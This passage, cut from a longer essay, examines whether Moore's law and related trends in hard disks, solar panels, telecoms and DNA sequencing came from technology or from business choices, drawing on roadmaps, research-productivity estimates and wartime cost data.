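The groups also divided the processing cost among the manufacturing steps, with 35% going to lithography. A company developing lithography machines for the 1998 generation therefore knew that its customers wanted to print 0.25-micrometre features for about $1.33 per square centimetre.

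Almost 300 people took part in a 1994 revision of the roadmap. It was based on the assumption that Moore's law would continue, with the complexity of chips quadrupling every three years until 2010. Many experts doubted this, but nobody could agree on a slower rate, so the organisers kept the old one.

The roadmap mattered because organizations with money to spend used it. SEMATECH adopted it as its strategic plan, and the federal government consulted it when deciding which chip research to fund. In The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* (2009), Kevin Kelly quotes Raj Gupta, the head of the materials company Rohm and Haas, as saying that the roadmap specified how well new materials had to perform and by what date. Writing the roadmap cost only about $1 million a year, in an industry that expected sales of more than $135 billion in 1995, but meeting its targets cost much more.

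The industry met some of the 1992 roadmap's targets early, some very late, and some not at all. Intel was selling processors with 0.18-micrometre features in 1999, two years ahead of schedule. Memory chips with 16 billion bits, due in 2007, arrived only around 2018. Logic chips have never reached the planned 1,250 square millimetres, and today's lithography machines can't print one much larger than 800. Perhaps few customers wanted such large chips once transistors had shrunk faster than planned. All of these targets had the same authors and official backing, so a shared target was clearly not enough to guarantee a result.

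The roadmap became international in the late 1990s. Its final edition came out on 8 July 2016 (Lobner, July 2016). Suppliers could still plan from a successor roadmap, which covered whole systems as well as chips, and from the one imec kept publishing. By then, so few companies were building leading chip factories that a supplier could talk to all of them directly. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, works out with its customers what they will need over the next fifteen years, according to IO+'s *The limits of innovation* (2026).

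It is hard to tell whether the end of the shared roadmap in 2016 slowed progress, because innovations had already been arriving later than planned for about a decade. The slowdown and the shrinking number of chip makers probably helped to end the roadmap, rather than the other way round.

### A prophecy that companies had to fulfil

Moore came to describe his law as "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". In a 1996 article quoted in The Technium, he said everyone in the industry knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it. In 2005, he called the law "really about economics". Carver Mead, the Caltech engineer who named the law, put more emphasis on belief, arguing that people put energy into making something happen once they believe it is possible.

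Economics and belief both help explain the pace, because each company's best decision depends on what it expects the others to do. A new chip factory pays off only if the right machines and materials are ready when it opens, and suppliers develop those only if they expect somebody to build the factory. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody argues that Moore's Law solved this coordination problem by giving everyone the same target. Firms needed one because they had moved much of their long-range research to suppliers, universities and consortia, and no firm could see everything the others were doing. Even chief executives felt unable to slow down, because they believed their competitors and partners wouldn't.

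Mody cites the historian David Brock, who compares Moore's law to an act of Congress that leading institutions passed because it helped them coordinate. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie called economics "an engine, not a camera", meaning that economic theories help to create the markets they describe, and Mody thinks Moore's law works in the same way.

This account fits the 1990s well, but the trend is older than the roadmaps, and Kelly objects that such trends often begin before anyone notices them. Moore's recollection supports Kelly, since he told Mollick (2006) that in 1975 probably nobody was planning a business around the forecast.

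Mollick attributes the pace of the following decade to foreign competition. From 1976 to 1979, the Japanese government paid $250 million, 40% of the cost, towards a joint research programme for five electronics companies. The next big product was a memory chip with about 64,000 bits. American firms tried to build it with new techniques they would need for the following generation, and nearly all ran into trouble. Mollick argues that a few years earlier, this would have delayed the whole generation of chips. Instead, Japanese firms upgraded their existing designs and reached the market almost two years before most of the Americans. By 1983, Japan had three-quarters of the world market for such chips.

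The cost of each chip fell quickly as a company made more of them, so a latecomer had high costs but had to match the low prices of rivals already producing in volume. Trying to jump ahead was also dangerous, as the American firms had discovered. Competition therefore kept companies close to a common pace without a written plan. Mack, in IEEE Spectrum, gives the same explanation for why the prophecy kept coming true.

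The prediction was also easier to fulfil because people kept adjusting it. Moore's 1975 chart has no chips from 1965 to 1968, because he was plotting the most complex chips that manufacturing allowed and no product in those years came close. Popular articles by Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the chart without that explanation, so growth looked smoother than it had been. Mollick fitted a curve to 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that their density doubled about every 26 months, a rate that people were also calling Moore's law.

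Much of the evidence for the self-fulfilling prophecy comes from people who ran the industry, who had some reason to credit vision and effort. The 64,000-bit chip is better evidence, because one group of companies fell behind and the rest of the industry did not wait for them.

### Changing the length of a generation

A process generation is a new manufacturing method that roughly doubles the number of transistors in a given area. Chip makers used to introduce one every three years. When they realised how regular this was, Moore recalled in The Technium, they moved to two years to get ahead of the competition. "We changed the slope," Moore said. (IBM did much the same with its targets for disk drives.)

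The change raised the growth in density over a decade from about tenfold to 32-fold. Chip makers sped up because they wanted to beat competitors, though engineers still had to find a way to do it. Some of the gain may also have just come earlier than it otherwise would have. If transistors can shrink only so far, a faster schedule reaches that limit sooner but doesn't let them shrink any further.

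Intel later had to slow down. Its 14-nanometre chips came out in 2014, and it planned a 10-nanometre generation for 2016 but did not make those chips in large numbers until 2019. Intel had tried to increase density 2.7-fold in one step instead of the usual doubling, and the methods it chose proved very hard to get working. American memory makers had made a similar mistake in the early 1980s, with a similar result. TSMC began mass production of its 7-nanometre generation, with roughly the density Intel was aiming for, in 2018, and followed it with a 5-nanometre generation in 2020. The delay therefore held back the frontier much less than it held back Intel, which lost its lead.

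Nvidia has recently sped up its releases, with new data-centre chips every year instead of about every two. Blackwell came out in 2024, an improved version in 2025 and Rubin in 2026. This schedule concerns products rather than manufacturing, so it isn't comparable to Moore's. The 2024 and 2025 chips used the same process, a refinement of the one used for the H100 in 2022. Nvidia can choose to redesign its chips, add memory or join more silicon together every year, but it doesn't control whether TSMC has a denser process ready each year.

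### Eighteen times as much research

If the pace depended on effort, it matters how much effort it took. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They defined

research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

For chips, Bloom and colleagues assumed that the number of transistors on a processor grew at a constant rate, doubling every two years. They estimated the number of researchers from spending. According to a 2017 version of the paper, they added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers and divided it by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of such people the money could have hired, even if some of it actually paid for equipment.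 Between 1971 and 2014 that number rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

The factor depends on whose research is counted. Conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung also did research unrelated to processors. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each company's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, they got a factor of only 8. A broader count that gave less weight to conglomerates produced 26. Counting Intel alone gives 347, but this mostly reflects the growth of Intel itself, which was three years old in 1971 and did 0.4% of the industry's research.

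The estimate would be too high if the data missed more research in the early years than later. Bloom and colleagues tried to prevent this by including companies that have since disappeared or declined, such as Fairchild. Military and other government research is harder to include because it was important early on and company accounts may omit much of it.

Rival firms may also have duplicated some of the added research by solving the same problems separately. Bloom and colleagues assume that doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. If progress instead rises with the number of researchers to the power of 3/4, an alternative they also tested, productivity fell by a factor of about 9 (18^0.75).

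Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to measuring researchers' productivity by percentage growth in chip density. After 25 doublings, chips were about 33 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so it seems odd to be surprised that the next doubling takes more people than the first. Measured by transistors added, researchers have become enormously more productive. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but percentage growth is still the relevant measure for a forecast that computing will keep doubling, and the cost of that growth has risen.

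The study can't show what would have happened with less research, since the industry has only one history. A simple model gives an idea of what is at stake. Suppose that the growth rate rises in proportion to research and falls as chips get more complex:

growth rate = a × research ÷ (transistors per chip)^β

If research rises 18-fold over 43 years while doubling continues every two years, β must be about 0.19. We can use that value to rerun the model with less research.

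| Research from 1971 to 2014 | Doublings | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Rises 18-fold, as it did | 21.5 | 2.0 years |
| Half as much in every year | 16.7 | 2.6 years |
| Stays at the 1971 level | 10.1 | 4.3 years |

By this calculation, chips in 2014 would have had about 1/27 as many transistors if research had been halved throughout. By the half-spending test proposed at the start, Moore's law falls somewhere between fixed and dependent on choices. Growth in the research budget mattered more than its size. With a flat budget, transistor counts would have been doubling only about every eight years by 2014.

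These numbers depend heavily on the model. If much of the research was duplication, the industry could have spent much less and made almost as much progress. The model also assumes that extra money always produces extra progress, which is part of what needs proving.

### Fewer factories, and the price of a transistor

*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2019) puts the price of a new leading-edge factory at $7 billion in 2017. Designing a new generation of chips and getting it into production cost about as much again. Of the 25 companies that made the most advanced chips around 2000, only three were still making the necessary investments. GlobalFoundries dropped out in 2018, when it gave up its plans for a 7-nanometre generation. The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers Is Ending* (2019) links that decision to the worsening economics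 of smaller transistors.

In the early 2000s, the combined cost of a leading factory and its manufacturing process was rising about 13% a year, while the whole industry's sales grew about 5%. To keep that cost at the same fraction of its sales, a company had to increase its market share by nearly 8% a year. Companies could do this for a while by taking over the customers of those that left the industry. But at that rate, one of three equal firms would have the entire market after about 15 years.

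Thompson and Spanuth made a similar projection, in which only one manufacturer would be left sometime between 2026 and 2032, with the yearly fixed costs of one new factory equal to the whole industry's revenue. They meant this as proof that the trends had to break, and thought that manufacturers would have to slow down. At the end of 2026, three companies are still at the frontier: TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

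Expensive factories can still make cheap transistors if they produce enough of them. For decades, the cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon hardly changed. Mack gives three reasons in IEEE Spectrum. The share of chips that worked rose from about 20% in the 1970s to between 80% and 90%. Wafers got bigger, so many steps processed more chips at once. And although lithography machines cost 100 times as much in 2015 as 35 years earlier, they also worked 100 times as fast.

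Some of these gains can't happen again. Raising the share of working chips from 20% to 85% cuts the cost per good chip by more than 75%, but raising it from 85% to 100% would cut the cost by only 15%. Wafers have stayed at 300 millimetres since the early 2000s. Once such savings ran out, a denser process could cost more per transistor than the one it replaced. The Next Platform reported in 2019 that Samsung and Qualcomm believed this was already happening with the newest generations.

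It is hard to tell whether transistors are still getting cheaper to make, because manufacturers keep their costs secret and their prices include profit. But the roadmap imec published in 2026 allows a rough calculation. Its planned density gains come to about 10% a year, so transistors will get cheaper only if the cost of processing silicon rises more slowly than that. Mack found that this cost rose by almost exactly 10% a year in the decade before 2015. If it rises that fast again, a transistor in 2038 will cost about the same as one in 2026.

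Maarten Voncken, a director in ASML's research organisation, told IO+ in December 2026 that economics rather than technical possibility is the main limit for now. ASML sells the machines, so it has an interest in this view. Voncken also pointed out that if transistors stop shrinking, customers will need more wafers, and so more machines. Even so, his view about economics is consistent with the calculation, in which density keeps rising while the financial reason to pay for it weakens.

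Computing could keep getting cheaper for a while even if the cost per transistor stopped falling, because better designs and lower-precision arithmetic can get more computation from each transistor. As these gains run out, the cost of transistors will matter more.

### Specialised chips and the market that paid for progress

Chip makers could invest so much in general-purpose processors because almost everyone bought them. Intel alone spent $183 billion on research and factories from 2008 to 2017. Better processors attracted more buyers, whose money paid for the next improvement. Thompson and Spanuth argue that this cycle can also run backwards, and that specialised chips are helping to reverse it.

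Their argument starts from the slowdown in general-purpose processors, whose performance per dollar improved 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 but less than 10% a year after 2008. Suppose a specialised chip gives ten times the performance per dollar of a general-purpose one for some task. At the old rate, general-purpose processors would catch up in about six years, and few companies would pay to design a chip whose advantage would be so brief. At 10% a year, catching up takes 24 years. Buyers with suitable tasks therefore switch to specialised chips, leaving fewer customers to pay for the next general-purpose processor. That processor then improves more slowly, which gives more buyers a reason to switch.

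Specialised chips might also weaken the market for leading-edge factories. These chips often use older manufacturing processes, and because they are expensive to design, owners tend to keep them longer. Thompson and Spanuth expected computing to split, with fast progress for tasks that suit specialised chips, slow progress for everything else, and slower progress overall.

The AI boom has confirmed the first half of this prediction. AI chips have improved much faster in performance per dollar than general-purpose processors have, and Nvidia's best chips have become slower at the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use.

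The prediction about factories has been less accurate. AI companies buy specialised chips in enormous numbers and replace them quickly, so they have become some of the most important customers for advanced manufacturing. Thompson and Spanuth assumed that specialised markets would be small compared with the market they took customers from, and AI turned out to be an exception. They were partly right about older processes, though, since Nvidia's 2024 and 2025 chips used a process one generation behind the one in Apple's newest phones. Phone buyers have usually paid for the first year or two of a new generation, and AI chips have moved to it afterwards.

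Factories also connect the two lanes more closely than one would expect from the argument. The same production lines can make AI chips, phone chips and general-purpose processors, so money from AI helps pay for smaller transistors that all of them can use. That money does not pay for designing better general-purpose processors, which also compete with AI chips for factory space.

The boom has therefore postponed the financing problem but may not have solved it. Personal computers and phones have billions of buyers, whereas a few companies account for most spending on AI data centres. If those companies cut back, the remaining customers would have to cover the fixed costs of factories built for a much larger market. The next generation of chips might then come later even if the technology were ready.

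### What money and belief did not buy

There is fairly strong evidence that business choices affected the pace. Chip makers shortened the time between chip generations to beat competitors, Japanese firms kept to a schedule that most American ones missed, and research budgets had to grow many times over. But this evidence comes mostly from efforts that worked, and the industry tried just as hard at some things that failed or arrived very late.

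According to Mack, chip makers expected lithography with extreme ultraviolet light as early as 2004. The whole industry wanted it, and several of the largest companies paid for its development. Money and persistence eventually produced the technology, but it did not reach mass production until 2019. Until then, chip makers had to print the finest patterns in several passes, which made chips more expensive.

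Other efforts to keep the pace failed. When Moore revised his law in 1975, he was counting on a new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, that Intel was preparing to sell. Mollick recounts that Intel gave it up because natural background radiation caused too many errors. Processor makers later expected clock speeds of 30 gigahertz and had strong commercial reasons to reach them, but heat limited them to around 4.

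The companies that failed at these things were often the same ones that succeeded in shrinking transistors, with similar budgets and confidence. Shrinking differed because, for about thirty years, it made transistors cheaper, faster and more efficient at the same time. Each generation worked well enough to fund the next. Research spending and belief could affect how fast companies shrank transistors, but they didn't create the benefits of shrinking them.

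For the same reason, the 18-fold figure is a poor guide to how much research further progress would take. Extending it suggests that another 30 years of doubling every two years would take about 7.5 times as much research as in 2014, which a growing industry might be able to afford. But the estimate assumes that a given increase in research will keep shrinking transistors as much as it did in the past, and imec's roadmap already shows density doubling only about every seven years.

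## What comparisons and natural experiments show about inevitability

Comparing chipmaking with other technologies is a partial substitute for rerunning its history with less money or weaker competition. Some of these technologies improved under very different conditions, and a few were already improving steadily when a law, a rival or a war suddenly changed their market.

### Kelly's argument

In 2009, Kelly used comparisons of this kind in The Technium to argue that Moore's law is partly built into the technology. Moore and Mead had attributed the trend to economics and belief. Kelly replied that belief can't be enough, because people in other industries would also want such a trend and don't have one. The examples were solar panels and batteries, which Kelly said had improved for two decades, but not exponentially.

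Kelly also looked for three signs that a trend comes from the technology itself. The first is that the trend began before anyone noticed it, so it cannot have started as a self-fulfilling prophecy. The density of data on magnetic disks was growing exponentially from 1956, nine years before Moore's paper and about fifty years before the disk trend had a name. The second is that the trend continues when one device replaces another, so it cannot depend on a single invention. Kelly's evidence for this was Kurzweil's curve of computing since 1900. The third is that technologies improve at different rates in the same economy, with the same investors and expectations, so the difference presumably comes from the technologies. Kelly gave a doubling time of 21 months for processor power and 16 months for the density of memory chips, which works out to a 52-fold gain in processor power and a 181-fold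 gain in memory density over ten years.

Kelly then collected examples of steady exponential improvement in performance and noticed that they all involved working with very small things, such as transistors, pixels and genes. Making such things smaller takes little energy, whereas bigger or faster aircraft need much more. The doubling times in the collection ran from 8 to 30 months. Mark Kryder, who had recently been technology chief of the disk maker Seagate, attributed this narrow range to product development schedules. He argued that a company needs one or two years to bring out a new product, and that almost any engineer can double performance in that time, while a fivefold improvement is very hard. Kelly objected that engineers in other fields keep similar schedules without producing exponential trends.

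Kelly thought Moore's law was inevitable only in a limited sense. Any civilisation that discovered microchips would, in his view, get at least 25 doublings out of them, but its economy would set the pace. He believed that even a Soviet-style world would have had a Moore's law, though a slower one. The real Soviet Union can't settle this, because its computer industry copied so many Western designs. Kelly also expected every exponential trend to flatten eventually, after which people would start measuring something else.

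The essay's opening example casts doubt on these signs. In 1953, the US Air Force plotted the speed of the fastest aircraft and found that the curve reached orbital speed within four years. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. The trend had begun before anyone plotted it and had survived the change from propellers to jets. Yet aircraft soon stopped getting faster, and their gains in speed had never come from making things smaller. A steady percentage rate would also not have produced the forecast. Kelly's figures are 6.8 kilometres an hour in 1903 and 1,215 in 1953, and extending the average growth between them gives orbital speed only around 1983. Satellites arrived 26 years earlier because two governments were racing to build long-range rockets.

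### Solar panels and batteries

Later prices weaken Kelly's two counterexamples, solar panels and batteries. When Kelly wrote, solar panels had been following a roughly exponential trend, getting about 10% cheaper each year since around 1980, although a shortage of refined silicon had interrupted the fall in the mid-2000s. The price that Baumgärtner and Farmer give for 2023 is about two-thirds below the 2013 price, a fall of about 11% a year. The research firm BloombergNEF put the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack at more than $1,100 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and $137 in 2020, a fall of about 19% a year.

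Kelly's battery chart showed energy density, which has risen much more slowly than the price has fallen. A battery's chemistry limits how much energy it can hold per kilogram, and no solar cell can convert more than 100% of the sunlight that reaches it. Neither limit stopped manufacturers from making the products more cheaply. Whether batteries count as an exponential technology therefore depends on whether one plots their price or their energy density.

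This removes the comparison that Kelly's reply to Moore and Mead depended on. He needed technologies for which people wanted exponential progress and paid for it but didn't get it. After 2000, governments subsidised solar panels and batteries heavily, manufacturers built enormous factories, and prices fell exponentially. This is what one would expect if belief and money drove such trends, though solar prices had been falling for about twenty years before the largest subsidies began.

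The link with miniaturisation has to be weaker too, because a solar panel must be large to catch much sunlight. Most of the chemicals and metals in Farmer and Lafond's sample also became steadily cheaper without getting smaller. Steady exponential falls in cost are fairly common, and technologies that shrink seem to differ mainly in how fast their costs fall. The price of solar panels falls by 10% to 11% a year, so it takes about six to six and a half years to halve. Transistor costs halved about every 17 months in the series that the forecasting studies used.

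That difference in speed is the strongest part of Kelly's argument. Solar power has had decades of enthusiasm and a great deal of money, but it has never improved nearly as fast as chips. Small differences are less convincing, because industries in the same economy get different amounts of money and different engineers. The gap between processors and memory chips could easily reflect what their makers chose to work on.

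### How the pace of hard disks changed

Hard disks show how much the pace of one technology can vary while its basic design stays the same. Thompson and Best wrote in *The future of magnetic data storage technology* (2000) that an engineer from IBM's first disk project would easily understand a description of a modern drive. A small head moves over a spinning disk and records each bit by magnetising an area in one of two directions. The usual measure of progress is areal density, the number of bits per square inch. Its exponential growth is known as Kryder's law, after the 2005 Scientific American article *Kryder's Law*.

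In Kelly's history of the trend, IBM had most of the control. From 1956 to 1991, IBM held the important patents and raised density by about 25% a year, which kept its profits comfortable. In the 1980s, new competitors began making smaller drives, whose densities were lower than IBM's but rising faster. In 1990, IBM set a target of 60% a year. Competitors spent more on research to keep up, IBM did the same, and by the late 1990s density was growing by more than 100% a year.

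Early growth was less steady than this history suggests. If density had grown by 25% a year from the first drive's 2,000 bits per square inch, it would have reached about 4 million in 1991, but the IBM drive of that year had 132 million, according to Computer History Museum's *1990*. The museum's entry for *2014* gives growth rates of 50% a year until 1971 and about 25% a year for the next twenty years. The table's figures for the faster periods come from *Technological impact of magnetic hard disk drives on storage systems* (Grochowski and Halem, 2003), and those for the years around 2010 come from *Future Storage Landscape* (Fontana, 2012). The latest rate comes from *Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead* (2025).

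| Period | Growth in density per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–1971 | 50% | 1.7 years |
| 1971–1991 | about 25% | 3.1 years |
| 1991 to the late 1990s | 60% | 1.5 years |
| Late 1990s to about 2003 | about 100% | 1 year |
| Until 2010 | about 40% | 2.1 years |
| Just after 2010 | about 20% | 3.8 years |
| Mid-2020s | 8% | 9 years |

From 1957 to 2015, disk density grew by an average of 41% a year, almost exactly the pace of Moore's law, but the rate ranged from about 20% to 100%. Kelly's doubling times for processors and memory chips correspond to 49% and 68% a year, and Kelly took that much smaller gap as evidence of an intrinsic difference. The historian Tom Gardner pointed out to StorageNewsletter that disks beat Moore's law if the comparison starts in the 1980s, but not if it starts with the first drive.

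There is good evidence that the 25% rate was partly IBM's choice. By 1989, its Almaden laboratory had recorded 1 billion bits per square inch, as MIT Technology Review's *The Big, Bad Bit Stuffers of IBM* (1998) recounts. The densest product IBM shipped the next year held 107 million bits per square inch. Products always lag behind laboratory records, but reaching the laboratory's density would have taken ten years at 25% annual growth and less than five at 60%. IBM's *Competitive Storage Technology*, a confidential paper from 1989 or 1990, explains that the company had used conservative designs in its best drives to make them more reliable. It also warns that Hitachi had shipped a product with twice the capacity of IBM's only a year after IBM released its own.

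IBM then changed its target and reorganised its research. Almaden had been at risk of closure, and its scientists had cared more about getting credit for inventions than about getting them into products. By 1998, a third of Almaden's budget came from IBM's storage business, and researchers and product engineers shared a laboratory for building prototypes.

New technology also helped. Thompson and Best, who both worked for IBM, list several reasons for the faster growth after 1991. IBM had introduced a magnetoresistive head, which reads a bit through a change in electrical resistance and can detect much weaker magnetic fields. Independent suppliers of heads and disks had increased competition, and small drives, which took less time to design, had taken the lead. Thompson and Best add that the industry might have progressed more slowly if IBM had not decided to compete through technology. Fujitsu,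 Hitachi and Hewlett-Packard each developed magnetoresistive heads independently in 1994, four years after IBM's first product. Another company would therefore probably have sped up the trend, but perhaps several years later.

Customers got nearly all of the benefit. Grochowski and Halem found that the price of a drive changed little while its capacity grew, so when density grew at the rate r, the price per bit fell by r ÷ (1 + r). Storage got 37% cheaper each year when density grew 60% a year, and 50% cheaper when it grew 100%. Kryder thought a company could double the growth rate with less than twice the research money. If that also worked in reverse, halving the money would cut the growth rate by more than half, and growth in disk density would depend strongly on business choices. But this was a guess, made before the slowdown.

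### Why disks slowed down

Physics is the best explanation for the slowdown that began around 2010. A bit covers a few hundred magnetic grains. Halving every dimension of the recording system quadruples the density and cuts the volume of each grain to an eighth. Heat can flip a grain by chance, and the average time before this happens is roughly

10⁻⁹ seconds × e^(E/kT)

where kT measures the energy of thermal motion and E is the energy needed to flip the grain, which is proportional to its volume. When E is 40 kT, the grain keeps its direction for about seven years. In a grain with an eighth of the volume, E is 5 kT, and the data would vanish in less than a millionth of a second.

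Thompson and Best expected this effect to stop simple shrinking at about 40 gigabits per square inch. They thought that stronger magnetic materials, squarer bits and better error correction could raise the limit to between 100 and 200, and that magnetising the disk vertically could multiply it by another two to four. Makers did adopt vertical recording, and the IEEE Magnetics Society's *The Evolution and Revolutions in Disk Drive Recording* put its thermal limit near 1,000 gigabits. Drives reached that density in 2014. Earlier predicted limits, of 2, 7, 130 and 200 megabits, had been far too low. Thompson and Best expected theirs to do better because it came from thermodynamics, whereas most of the old limits reflected what engineers thought they could build.

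The next step was heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR), in which a laser briefly warms each spot so that the head can write on a material that holds its magnetisation more firmly. Seagate began to deploy it 23 years after first demonstrating it. Tom's Hardware's *High-capacity HDD roadmap* (2026) reports that Seagate now ships 44-terabyte HAMR drives, and TechSpot's *Seagate aims to launch 50TB HAMR hard drives in 2027* (2026) reports that the company aims to launch 50-terabyte ones in 2027. Density may therefore grow faster again for a while.

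The mergers that cut the number of disk makers from five to three took place in 2011 and 2012, too late to have started the slowdown. Bennato, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Mergers and innovation*, estimated what the companies would have done without the mergers and found that the mergers raised research spending and reduced patenting. They attribute the drop in patents mostly to less duplication and fewer patents taken out to block rivals. Seagate and Toshiba brought out more new models, but Western Digital brought out fewer. Igami and Uetake (2020), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, modelled the industry as it shrank from a dozen global makers to three. They found that innovation rises with competition and then levels off, and their simulations suggest that three firms are enough to avoid most of the harm from mergers. Neither study measures density directly, but together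 they suggest that mergers are unlikely to be the main cause of the slowdown.

Flash memory, which stores data on chips without moving parts, took most of the disk makers' customers. Fontana's figures show sales of 652 million drives in 2010, and the motor maker Nidec estimates that the industry shipped 125 million in the year to March 2025. But density growth had already slowed when sales were near their peak. The shrinking market could have delayed heat-assisted recording, because disk makers had fewer sales to fund its development. Disks have kept the cheapest part of the market. Western Digital says that flash drives cost six times as much per bit, and that disks hold 81% of the data in data centres.

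Magnetic tape has only about 7% of the storage market and three companies behind its main format, so a small market and weak competition should have hurt it at least as badly as disks. Yet its density still grows 27% a year. Tape uses a much larger area for each bit, which leaves it far from the thermal limit, and its makers can borrow techniques that disk makers have already developed. Demand for disks has also recovered with the growth of AI, but *Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2026) still describes disk density as growing more slowly than before.

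Disk density had all of Kelly's signs. It grew before anyone named the trend, continued through several generations of heads, and grew at its own rate. These signs gave no indication that growth would slow, and some people had made expensive plans assuming it never would. The Register (2014) describes a belief that anyone who could afford to store data for a few years could afford to store it forever. If the yearly cost of keeping data falls in line with the price per bit, storing it forever costs 3.5 times the first year's bill when density grows 40% a year, and 13.5 times when it grows 8%.

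### Telephone lines and DNA

Kelly's example of a law that changed a trend comes from Larry Roberts, the main designer of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. According to Roberts, the cost of sending a given amount of data halved every 79 months from before 1960 until deregulation in about 1993, and every 12 months after that. By his figures, the cost fell 10% a year before deregulation and 50% a year after it.

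The dates don't fit a simple story about deregulation. Kelly refers to a Telecommunications Act of 1993, but Congress passed the Telecommunications Act in 1996, and the American telephone monopoly had already been broken up in 1984. Roberts also mentions that optical fibre was in place by then, and that a new method called dense wavelength-division multiplexing let companies send many colours of light down the same fibre, each carrying its own data. The new method could have produced much of the change by itself.

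Competition can also lower prices by reducing profits, but not for long. If a monopoly charged twice what its service cost, removing all of its profit would halve the price once. If a price keeps halving every year, most of the decline must come from better technology, though deregulation may have determined how quickly companies installed it. Roberts's two rates cannot separate the effect of deregulation from that of fibre, but a comparison between countries might, because they opened their telephone markets in different years.

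DNA sequencing, the reading of genetic code, changed pace even more sharply without any change in the law. Kelly presented it in 2009 as another steady exponential trend. The biophysicist Rob Carlson, who compiled the data, said that cheaper computers contributed little to the gains, most of which came from new methods, cheaper chemicals and reading many pieces of DNA at once.

The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of sequencing a human genome at about $95 million in September 2001 and $7 million in October 2007, a halving about every 20 months. Then the institute's sequencing centres replaced the old method with machines that read millions of fragments in parallel. By October 2011 the cost was under $8,000, having halved about every five months. Since then it has halved only every two and a half to three years, reaching roughly $500 in 2022. Extending the 2001–2007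 trend to 2011 would have given a cost about 170 times too high.

This trend continued after its first technology was replaced, as Kelly's argument requires, but not at the same pace. Business and policy may have affected both turning points. The institute had been funding work on cheaper methods since 2004, and several companies were competing to sell the new machines. One of them, Illumina, later dominated the market, and the institute's cost figures include its suppliers' profits. The slowdown after 2011 could therefore be due to the method maturing, competition weakening, or both.

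### Costs in the Second World War

Deciding how much of a trend comes from production is hard in peacetime. Falling costs attract buyers, so production rises when costs fall even if it has no effect on them. Nordhaus showed how badly this can mislead. Suppose that costs fall at a rate a for outside reasons, and also fall with cumulative production according to Wright's law, with an exponent b. Demand grows at a rate d and also rises by ε% for every 1% fall in price. Someone who compares cost with cumulative production alone will then find an exponent of

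(a + bd) ÷ (aε + d)

With a = 0.05, b = 0.2, d = 0.1 and ε = 1, the estimate of b is 0.47 instead of the true 0.2. Each doubling of production then appears to cut costs by 28%, when it actually cuts them by 13%. Adding a separate term for time should fix this but seldom does in practice, because the effects of production and time are almost impossible to separate when production grows steadily, as Sahal's equivalence implies.

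War production avoids both difficulties. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) studied American military production, where battlefield needs largely determined demand. US defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942. From March 1942, the government's official criteria for placing contracts put speed of delivery first and didn't mention price. Orders also rose and fell abruptly. Ford began making one model of armoured car in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month in September, and was making far fewer by the following spring.

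Such swings let researchers separate production from time. In a month with huge output, a factory gains a lot of experience, while in a quiet month it gains little but the calendar moves on as usual. If costs fall mainly in the busy months, experience deserves the credit. If they fall just as fast in the quiet ones, something else must be lowering them. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer estimated both effects at once:

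monthly change in log cost = −a − b × (monthly change in log cumulative production)

They had three sets of data, partly from Ford's archives and from a formerly classified handbook of munitions costs.

| Data | Cost fall per month | Fall for each doubling of cumulative production | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour per unit: 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
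| Unit costs early and late in the war: 523 products | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices: seven branches of the army | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

Experience and time each account for roughly half of the fall in costs, and the published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reaches the same conclusion. The results are firmest for hours of labour. For contract prices, the effect of experience disappears when the model allows each branch its own time trend, but the estimate is then so uncertain that the original could still be right. Another weakness is that factories had made many of these products before the war, and the researchers had to estimate the quantities. Plausible changes to those estimates raise the share due to time, but not above about 70%.

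The half due to time may include progress that the war caused. In the labour data, that half amounts to more than 20% a year, many times the usual peacetime growth in productivity. The government paid for wartime research and new machinery, which probably caused some of this progress. The study therefore shows that extra production can lower costs, but not how much costs would have fallen without the war.

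War production also differed from chipmaking because factories mostly made large numbers of a fixed design, while chip makers keep replacing theirs. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Funk and Magee on technologies that improved a great deal in the laboratory before anyone sold them. Production experience cannot explain those improvements. Even so, the wartime split can illustrate a middle position. If time and production each caused half of the historical fall in transistor costs, and the growth rate of cumulative production then halved, transistors would become about 42 times cheaper in ten years. The fall would be 12-fold under Wright's law and 145-fold under the generalised Moore's law.

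### Tests that can be used on other trends

Changes that come from outside an industry, such as a war, a court ruling or a sudden loss of funding, are the most informative because they depend less on what engineers have just discovered. IBM may have raised its target in 1990 partly because its laboratory had shown that faster progress was possible, so the technology could have influenced the decision as well as being influenced by it. The tests below examine what happened to a trend when conditions changed, and whether it depended on one group of people or one device.

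| Test | Sign of a technologically fixed trend | What happened in one case | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding changed | The pace stays about the same | Disk density grew faster after IBM raised its target in 1990 | Companies spend more when they see that progress has become easier |
| The law changed | The pace stays about the same | Data transmission became cheaper much faster after deregulation | New technology arrived at about the same time |
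| Competition changed | The pace stays about the same | Disk mergers had mixed effects on innovation, and density had slowed before them | Companies often merge because their industry is already slowing |
| Demand changed | Costs fall as fast when orders dry up | About half of the wartime fall in costs followed production | The same government also paid for research and machinery |
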